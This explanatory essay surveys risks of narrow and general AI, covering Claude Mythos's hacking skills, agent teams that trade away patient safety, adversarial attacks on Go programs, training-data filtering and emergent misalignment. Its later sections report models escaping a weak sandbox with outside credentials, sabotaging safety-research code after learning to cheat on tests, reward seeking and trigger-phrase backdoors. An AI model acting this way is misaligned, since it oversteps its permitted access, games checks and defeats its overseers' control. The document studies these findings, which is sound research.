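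Richard Ngo, who devised the t-AGI scheme, has also surveyed the risks that would remain if AI systems were narrow and had no goals of their own. He worried about manipulation partly because it is well suited to narrow training. Many people can give a system detailed feedback, influencing one person depends little on the rest of the world, and the data stay useful because human psychology changes slowly. He expected officials to act promptly against manipulation aimed at them personally, but thought propaganda aimed at the public would be harder to restrict and could help a dictator take power. AI could then help the dictator keep power, because a regime needs fewer loyal people when machines do more of the work of control. Ngo also worried about new weapons that might upset the balance between nuclear powers.

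Ngo was more sceptical of a scenario from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. AI systems in this scenario become very good at pursuing easily measured goals, such as a low rate of reported crime, and people gradually lose their influence over the future. Ngo objected that a police system could hide the true crime rate only if it also kept surveys and studies from revealing it, despite determined human opposition. That would take reasoning about as general as a person's, so he saw the scenario as a familiar case of an AGI with the wrong goals.

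Christiano replied that he had not meant the scenario to be about narrow systems and had in mind systems that understood the world in detail. Ngo then removed the criticism from one version of his essay. They still disagreed about how likely the scenario was, but neither argued that narrow systems alone would cause it. Ngo's other worries do not depend on whether narrow systems could cause harm alone, because they involve dictators and propagandists, who have general intelligence themselves.

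### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, a sudden improvement in one dangerous skill led Anthropic to restrict the release of a model. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because of the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. Apple, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations could use it to repair their software before anyone else had a similar model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that Anthropic provided $100 million in credits for this work.

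Mythos Preview is not a narrow system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model at the time and reports large improvements on many benchmarks. Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks. Its hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. A developer can therefore produce a dangerous skill without aiming for one.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence after some people suspected exaggeration. It assessed finding flaws and exploiting them separately, and found a clear advance in exploiting them. On an index that combines about 15 benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, in *Measuring LLMs' ability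 to develop exploits* (2026), say that the ability to exploit flaws was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting Mythos Preview's release.

It is less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging which flaws were serious, which saves time for the people who check its reports.

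The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes an independent test in which models attacked a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by May a newer version was finishing the attack in six of ten attempts.

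With so many steps, steady progress can look like a sudden jump. If each step has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of finishing all 32 is p³². That is 3% when p is 90%, 30% when p is 96.3%, and 60% when p is 98.4%. Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* similarly describes the model as showing a dangerous threshold effect. A forecaster who recorded only completed attacks would have seen none until shortly before they became common.

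In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus doubts that Mythos Preview is an AGI but calls the question a red herring, because a system can cause harm without being one.

### When there is too little time to respond

Greater speed can make an AI system more dangerous when attackers and defenders are racing each other. Davis argues that speed only saves time, because a slow machine can do anything a fast one can if its users are willing to wait, but this holds only for a problem that stays the same while someone works on it. Suppose attackers need 40 days to turn a newly announced software flaw into a working attack, and a hospital needs 30 days to install the repair. The hospital is safe, but if AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, it is exposed for 29 days. Epoch AI concludes that wide access to models like Mythos would force organisations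 to repair flaws much faster.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a more general warning in 1960, which Critch and Krueger quote. If a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene in time, they need to be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want. One of his examples is a very narrow program that only maximises a bottle factory's production. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles nobody will buy, before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

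Davis proposes giving a dangerous machine an off switch that it cannot block. He considers this easy to build, but someone still has to decide to use it. If an operator takes five minutes to notice a problem, a system running at 10,000 times human speed has had the equivalent of 35 days to act. An automatic switch would be quicker, but it would respond only to problems its designers had foreseen.

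### When many agents share the work

A team of AI agents can behave less safely than one of its members would alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient.

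No program could meet both the safety target and the cost target. The test group had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the average cost per patient would be at least (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100, or $1,445. The agents had to choose between safety and savings, and the teams generally chose less safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis cases than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only one to five points for two less capable models.

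More capable models do not always have a wider gap. When the job was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from how the same team behaved on another job.

To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the danger to patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did all three less often. They tended to stay within their assigned parts and sometimes left problems they saw to someone else. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis job. Adjusting for the three behaviours reduced the difference to four points, so diffusion of responsibility could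 account for most of it. It explained much less of the gap in news recommendation.

Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. On the sepsis job, telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably help either. The best remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. Human organisations use similar arrangements. The experiments covered only Claude models and jobs with built-in conflicts between goals. They used the single agent's choice as a standard of comparison, not as the only correct answer.

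Those agents shared a goal, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people and draw on the same limited resource. It compared a single agent acting for everyone with a team of agents, one per person, that could exchange messages. In three of the paper's four settings, two Claude models scored as follows.

| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
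|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget, share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release with few test machines, share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Fully booked clinic, urgent and displaced patients both rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

Larger teams sometimes did less. With the computing budget, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of 16, so the average number of active agents fell from 2.6 to 1.6. At the clinic, when patients' details arrived over several calls and the Opus 5 team failed to book an urgent patient in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases, so lack of information was usually not the problem. Instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from any caller raised the team's success rate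 to 95.3%, above that of the single agent.

Copies of one model can also make the same mistake at the same time. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents choose between roads. After a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, almost all the agents took the same road. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by being the only one to switch. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road.

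None of these teams was hostile or especially powerful. A collective superintelligence with the same habits would do more damage, because more would depend on its decisions.

### When people cannot check the work

A quality superintelligence would produce work that people could not have done themselves and often could not judge. Their inability to judge it matters less where a reliable test exists. Lean can check a proof that no mathematician has read, but no such checker exists for an economic policy or for a drug's effects over 30 years.

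People could still judge a system by its results, as they judge a doctor whose reasoning they cannot follow. Ngo and Christiano disagreed about how well this would work. Christiano imagined developers training a system on how people rate its results after a week and approving it based on ratings after a year, although people care about how they would rate the results after a century. A system that aimed only to look successful could pass both tests. Ngo had more confidence in the slower test because he expected thousands of people to spend years studying what the most powerful systems did, and the systems would not have been trained to fool them. Christiano replied that developers would look for ways to train on whatever measure they used for approval, which would narrow the difference between the two tests.

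Ngo's argument seems stronger for narrow systems than for broad ones. A drug-design program that has no concept of an examiner cannot set out to deceive one. But if the test has a flaw, training will favour drugs that score well because of the flaw, regardless of what the program understands about people.

### Blind spots of superhuman Go programs

Narrow superhuman systems can also fail in situations that a beginner would handle. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by self-play, like AlphaZero. It is superhuman when it examines about 64 positions before each move. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent solely to beat it. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that this opponent won 97.3% of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

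The adversary beats KataGo, a superhuman Go program, without playing Go well in general. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Human novices can easily learn to avoid this trap. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the attack still worked when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

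Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs by training new adversaries against each repaired program.

| Repair | New adversaries' results | Positions per move for the repaired program |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on examples of the attack, to December 2023 | Won 65% with a new version of the ring attack | 4,096 |
| The same program | Won 91% with a different trick, in which the program gives away two stones | 512 |
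| More practice of the same kind, to May 2024 | Won 56% with a larger ring | 65,536 |
| Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence | Won 81% | 512 |
| A different type of neural network | Still won with ring attacks | Not comparable |

The repairs worked against attacks the programs had already faced and made new attacks harder at high levels of search. But each repaired program still lost to new attacks, most of them variants of the old one. Training the adversary that won 81% of its games took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat.

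Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be an easy game in which to make an AI reliable. The programs are far better than people, an opponent has only a limited set of legal moves, and defending against attacks is part of the game. Changing the type of network did not remove the programs' weaknesses, so they suspect that self-play causes them. A program that practises only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges. If so, the training method that produces superhuman skill within days may also leave gaps that ordinary tests of strength do not reveal. A narrow system running a power grid could perform very well for years and then fail in a situation its training never covered.

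A hostile narrow system might also have blind spots that defenders could exploit, but they would probably have trouble finding them. The researchers who found blind spots in a Go program could play against a fixed copy of it as often as they liked. The developer of a dangerous system could test it the same way before releasing it, but someone under attack from an unfamiliar system would probably have no copy to test and too little time.

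## Whether a system can be kept narrow on purpose

A developer who wants a narrow system can limit what it learns, or build a broad system and limit what people can do with it. AlphaZero stayed narrow without special effort because a program trained only on board positions cannot learn chemistry. Keeping a system narrow is harder in engineering or medicine, because the training material for either field covers many other subjects. Most of today's capable systems also start as general language models.

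### Drexler's distillation scheme

Four years before he published his services model, K. Eric Drexler proposed a way to turn a general system into narrow specialists. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) offers the method as a stopgap for a situation in which AI can already improve itself with no clear limit, nobody understands what the resulting systems contain, commercial pressure means that people will use them anyway, and nobody knows how to control a superintelligent agent.

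The scheme begins by giving the self-improving system an unusual task, which Drexler writes roughly as

Improve(initial AI, initial AI, shortest description that passes the tests) → distilled AI

The first entry is the AI that does the work, the second is the AI it rewrites, and the third is the standard for success. Drexler uses minimum description length (the MDL of the title) as the standard instead of the usual one, greater intelligence. The new system must therefore be as compact as possible and still pass a broad range of tests. It takes a course of study before each test, so it must be able to learn but need not know anything beforehand.

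Suppose the initial AI stores 50,000 English words at 100 bits each, or five million bits in total. A system that can learn the words during the course passes the same tests without storing them beforehand, so compression removes them. The distilled system can't deduce them again from logic alone, because logic doesn't determine whether people speak English or Chinese. Nor can it deduce history or most of biology. Drexler argues that it also can't deduce any detailed plan for acting on the outside world, since such a plan has to contain facts about that world. Mathematics and logic would probably survive the compression.

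Developers then control what the learner is taught, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. They give it general practice in learning, make several copies, and teach each copy a speciality from material they have checked. One copy might learn to prove theorems, another to design computers, and a third to solve the linked structural, thermal and aerodynamic problems of hypersonic aircraft. A second round of compression can remove whatever a specialist doesn't need for its job, including the ability to learn anything more.

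A specialist could also learn about the wider world from its tasks. One that designed thousands of bridges could infer a good deal about rivers, traffic and city budgets. Drexler proposes restarting the specialist from the same saved checkpoint for each task, so that it doesn't accumulate knowledge from earlier ones. If it needs a memory, it can store finished results in a catalogue, each in a compact standard form such as a theorem or a circuit.

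Most useful jobs need several specialist systems, so the last step joins them through fixed interfaces that each carry only one kind of content. In Drexler's engineering example, a "chat-and-sketch-bot" discusses the job with the customer, and another program turns the result into a formal physical specification. Behind that interface, some specialists propose designs, others test them in simulation, and a curator stores the good ones. No specialist both talks to the customer and does the engineering.

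### Drexler's warnings

Drexler did not think these techniques could ensure safety. Safe components can form a risky system, because specialists may together have abilities that none has alone. Designing a circuit and planning a campaign both involve finding means to an end, and he saw a continuum between the two, with no obvious point at which to separate them. He also thought it could be extraordinarily hard to judge what a capable system might infer from informal facts about the world. The scheme depends on developers applying it before the initial AI has reason to resist, although they could return to an earlier checkpoint if they were late.

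*Intelligence modules*, a post that discusses Drexler's idea, also warns that a part may be broader than its label. A language parser could be a general intelligence motivated to understand language, and it would pass every test of parsing. One remedy the post considers is making the program as short as possible, since a full general intelligence should take more code than a parser needs. That is reasonable for parsing but less reassuring for a broad job such as engineering, where the shortest program that does the work well might be a general reasoner.

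Language models already match part of the scheme. The code that trains a model is short compared with the trained model, so the learning procedure and the knowledge are separate, as Drexler wanted. A model's weights also don't change between conversations, so each conversation begins much like a restart from a checkpoint, although developers often give agents shared notes and databases that carry information over.

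Knowledge metering fits today's training methods much less well. Drexler's learner would become an expert from a small, checked course, while today's models need more text than anyone can audit before they can reason about anything. A model trained only on the small part of that text about aircraft would be a poor engineer. AlphaZero is the closest thing to a distilled specialist, but it had a perfect simulator of its domain.

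Drexler later relied less on keeping systems ignorant. According to the *Summary of Eric Drexler’s work on reframing AI safety*, he came to think that a system can have broad knowledge of the world and still focus strongly and safely on one task. His example is translation systems, which must represent the meaning of sentences on any subject but only translate them. Such a system is far easier to build than one under the 2015 scheme, but it lacks that scheme's main protection, which was that a system cannot misuse information it has no way to obtain.

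### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A weaker form of metering is to train a general model on nearly everything but leave out one dangerous subject. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, reports a controlled test of this using language models of 6.9 billion parameters. Some were trained from scratch on ordinary data, and others on the same kind of data with text related to biological weapons filtered out. The models trained on the filtered data did much worse on tests of that subject and as well as the others on unrelated tests.

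The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back, as someone who had downloaded an open model might. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times better than earlier methods that suppress knowledge after training. But they could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt. Filtering therefore protects poorly against a user who already has the right documents or a model that can search the web.

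In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot found that the model was getting better at hacking as training continued, although nobody had intended this. Moonshot traced the skill to security material scattered through the general data and to security tasks in the model's reinforcement learning. It removed both from the public version's training but kept ordinary coding tasks.

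Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test of recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores, including one for a rival open model from DeepSeek. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the three attempts are independent and all tasks are equally hard.

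| Model | Solved within three attempts | Implied success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | 13% |
| K3.1 Pro with the security data | 90.5% | 54% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 48% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. An attacker with unlimited runs can also recover most of the lost success rate with a few more attempts.

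Filtering probably worked better in *Deep Ignorance* for two reasons. First, O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training, whereas Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, which already had some skill at hacking. Second, much of what makes a pathogen dangerous is a matter of particular facts, like the vocabulary in Drexler's example, which a model can't derive from the rest of biology, whereas writing an exploit mostly takes a detailed understanding of how programs behave, which a model also learns from ordinary debugging. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains at once, with gains in every one. A developer who wants those gains in coding will find it hard to avoid some of them in hacking.

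Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtering met that standard, since the released model scored below DeepSeek's. Developers of open-weight models have few alternatives to filtering. They can't recall a model after people download it, and refusals are a weak barrier even when they are trained in. British and American government testers found that K3 helped with exploits and offensive operations without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

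### One model sold as two

A company that keeps its weights private can leave the skill in the model and restrict who can use it. Anthropic began doing this in June 2026, two months after it had limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two products built on the same model. Fable was available to everyone and had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the requests they caught were harmless. Mythos had safeguards lifted in some areas and went to a small group of people who defend software and infrastructure.

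Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the new models. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Programs called classifiers screen requests to Fable and block high-risk security work, such as writing exploits, and most biology research. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that an older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked security requests and Opus 5 answers the biology ones. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust.

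Fable is therefore close to the opposite of a narrow superintelligence. Its users get the newest model's ability in most subjects and an older model's in two. This is a much more practical way to limit a dangerous skill than retraining, because Anthropic can change the limits in a day and lift them for a hospital or a security firm. The limits also have to cover more than one model. On a test of rediscovering 1,829 known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and the cheaper Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off.

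The classifiers limit what users can obtain, but the model keeps every skill it had. They would not help if somebody stole the weights, and they do little about what the model might attempt on its own during an ordinary task. Anthropic tested the model's own behaviour separately, using more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) that was deliberately weak. Most scenarios were impossible to solve without leaving the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement, but the newer models also voiced more suspicion of being tested, which makes their behaviour elsewhere harder to predict.

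### Narrow training with broad effects

Filters and classifiers are meant to remove one skill from a general model. A developer could instead train a general model on one job and hope that nothing else changes. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in February 2025 a case where other behavior did change. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it.

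The researchers then asked the model about other topics, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave advice that could get the user hurt. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the eight questions make the effect look stronger than it usually is.

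Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models. One trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did one trained on the same insecure code with the user asking for it to teach a security class. The code alone therefore can't be the cause. Most likely, the misaligned model learned something about what sort of assistant would secretly hand over flawed code, and this carried over to other subjects. Another model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. It gave misaligned answers about half the time with the phrase and almost never without it, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have missed the problem.

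Later studies found the same effect with other material. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports, and got misaligned answers to general questions up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. The group then tried to train a model that gave bad medical advice but was otherwise normal. Medical examples alone did not achieve this, so they had to add a penalty for changes in the model's answers on other subjects, similar to the D_KL term in the loss for checkable tasks. They found that general misalignment fitted the medical examples more efficiently than the narrow change did, which helps explain why training tends to produce it.

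Checkable tasks can have this effect as well. In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, a model learned to cheat on coding exercises by exploiting flaws in the tests. It then misbehaved in unrelated situations. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this other misbehavior, even though the model kept cheating. OpenAI researchers also found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model that narrow training had misaligned. A developer who knows about the problem can therefore often fix it with little effort.

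The studies all began with a broad model, so their findings don't apply to a program like Stockfish, which has no general character to alter. They are evidence that training a broad model on a narrow task does not turn it into a narrow system, and that testing it only on that task can miss important changes.

### What varied training favours

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a mathematical account of how reinforcement learning can spread a trait that nobody rewarded. They derive a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, it is

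Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 for an answer that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and z̄ is the average of z. The weight w is the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive when answers with the trait tend to get larger weights.

Suppose a model gives ten equally likely answers, five right and five wrong, and four of the right answers and one of the wrong ones are boastful. Training doubles the relative weight of right answers. The covariance between an answer's weight and whether it is boastful is 0.15. Dividing this by the average weight of 1.5 gives an increase of 0.1, so the share of boastful answers rises from 50% to 60% even though tone did not affect the reward. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates of this kind closely tracked the traits of language models during training.

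*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a framework that bears on whether narrow training is safer. It predicts that, for the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

If a model practises 1,000 times in one environment, a trick specific to that environment and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards can each be reinforced up to 1,000 times. If the same 1,000 rounds are spread evenly over 100 environments, each specific trick can be reinforced only ten times, while the general habit can still be reinforced 1,000 times. Companies that train one model across hundreds of domains are doing the latter. If this reasoning is right, a specialist trained in a single environment would be less likely to learn the general habit, although it could still learn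 to exploit its own grader.

Evidence on the strength of this tendency is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of the model o3 from several stages of one training run and taught each that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so reward seeking may appear only after more reinforcement learning, or only with certain tasks. Neither experiment varied the number of environments while holding computing power fixed, as a direct test of the prediction would.

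### Proposals to stop short of general superintelligence

Several people have proposed that developers aim for narrow or limited systems as a matter of policy, but they propose different limits.

| Proposal | What it would rule out | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman's "humanist superintelligence" | Unbounded systems with a high degree of autonomy | Superhuman systems for particular problems, under human control |
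| Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* | Systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at once | Systems with only one or two of these properties, with lighter rules |
| The Statement on Superintelligence | Systems that far outperform everyone at essentially all cognitive tasks, until two conditions hold | Everything short of that |
| Karl von Wendt's *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* | AGI | Narrow AI |

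In November 2025 Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said he wants to build AI that mostly works on particular domains, and gave medicine as an early example. Microsoft had already built a diagnostic system that solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while practising doctors working without colleagues or reference books averaged about 20%. But this system coordinates several roles played by a general language model, and Microsoft got its best results with OpenAI's o3. Keeping such a system narrow therefore has to depend on limiting what Microsoft lets it do, because the underlying model's knowledge is very broad.

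Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, focuses on intelligence, generality and autonomy because each is fairly safe without the others. AlphaFold, for example, is highly intelligent in its domain but neither general nor autonomous. In a 2025 essay, he proposes strict legal liability for systems that combine all three properties. He also proposes limiting computing power to 10^27 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a running system. Computing power is much easier to inspect than generality. A training run at the limit would take about 290 days on 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and would be hard to hide.

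However, a fixed limit becomes weaker over time as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for the same result falls to a third each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after five years a run at the limit could match one that would need 243 times as much computation today. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would also restrict more of the specialised systems that Aguirre wants to keep.

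The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The threshold is so high that the prohibition would not cover a model that surpassed everyone at half of all cognitive tasks, or most of the dangerous systems in the previous section.

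Von Wendt, a German novelist who writes about AI risk, argues that narrow AI can provide most of what people hope to get from AGI. Someone who wants longer healthy lives or a stable climate wants particular discoveries, and a system that makes them doesn't also need to run a company or write speeches. AlphaFold supports this view. The mathematical results of 2026 count somewhat against it, because general models produced them first. A separate specialized system for every field would also cost more than a single general one. A policy of staying narrow would probably still deliver most of the benefits, but more slowly and at a higher cost.

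A system that is superhuman only at AI research is the hardest case for any rule that limits AI by breadth. Read literally, the Statement and von Wendt's essay both allow such a system, though the Statement would forbid using it to build a general superintelligence. Aguirre's limit on computing power might apply to it, and so might his concern with autonomy. Because skill at AI research could be used to develop the other skills, a rule meant to keep AI narrow would have to restrict this skill specifically, even in a system that did poorly at everything else.

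### Gwern's argument that tools become agents

Most of these proposals favour AI as a tool, which gives people answers and leaves the decisions to them. In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents, which act for themselves. One reason is that a person who must approve each step slows the work and costs money. Some agents at Anthropic, for example, spend most of their session time waiting for people.

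Gwern's other reason is that agents make better use of information. Suppose engineers know that a part breaks at some force between 0 and 1,024 newtons, and want to find that force to within one newton. A tool that learns from tests at randomly chosen forces needs roughly 1,000 of them. A system that chooses its own tests needs ten, because it can start at 512 newtons and halve the remaining range with each test. Choosing what to compute brings similar gains, as it did when AlphaGo Zero searched the most promising positions. So anyone who trains a tool for accuracy has a reason to let it make more choices.

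This second argument weakens the case for narrowness less than it first seems to. AlphaGo Zero's search can examine any position, but it has no influence on anything outside the board. A system that chooses which force to test next doesn't need the power to order equipment or hire staff. Making such choices does make a system an agent within its domain, and how much that matters depends on the domain. In business strategy, gathering the most useful information could mean contacting competitors or launching products, so there is little difference between a good adviser and a system that acts in the world.

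The economic argument is harder to answer. Drexler replies with his services model, in which superintelligent services exist before strong self-modifying agents are easy to build, which leaves less reason to want them. He is probably right that progress doesn't require such agents. Companies can still prefer them because they are cheaper or faster, and the use of coding agents at AI companies in 2026 fits Gwern's forecast well. People do keep control of decisions where mistakes are serious, as in hospitals. Aguirre's liability rules would extend this by making developers pay when highly autonomous general systems cause harm.

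### Competition

A developer that would rather build narrow systems still has to consider what its rivals are doing. If general models earn more money, a company that stays narrow has less to spend on its next model and may lose its best staff. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi quotes a discussion in which an OpenAI employee known as roon says that organisations tend to speed up the arrival of powerful AI and give more of themselves to it, whatever their original goal. thezvi thinks that most alternatives to letting AI take charge are unstable, and that all of them are at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI in the first place.

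Moonshot's filtering is a small piece of evidence that competition leaves some room for restraint. The company gave up 9.5 points on a test its customers might care about, and published the comparison. But it promised only to stay behind the best systems already available. If every developer follows that rule, the permitted level of skill rises whenever the leader improves. The freely available Kimi model's hacking score rose from 33% to 81% in a single upgrade while Moonshot kept to its rule.

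A firm limit would require government action. Rules for one domain at a time are the easiest to agree on because they place little burden on most companies. The Indian Express reports that China drafted export controls in October 2026 that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find security flaws. A limit on general ability would burden the leading companies far more, and several countries would have to accept inspections of their data centres. A plan by OpenAI's Boaz Barak, discussed by thezvi, would keep misaligned systems below the level at which they could endanger the world, with well-behaved AI doing much of the monitoring. The plan would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or implement one.
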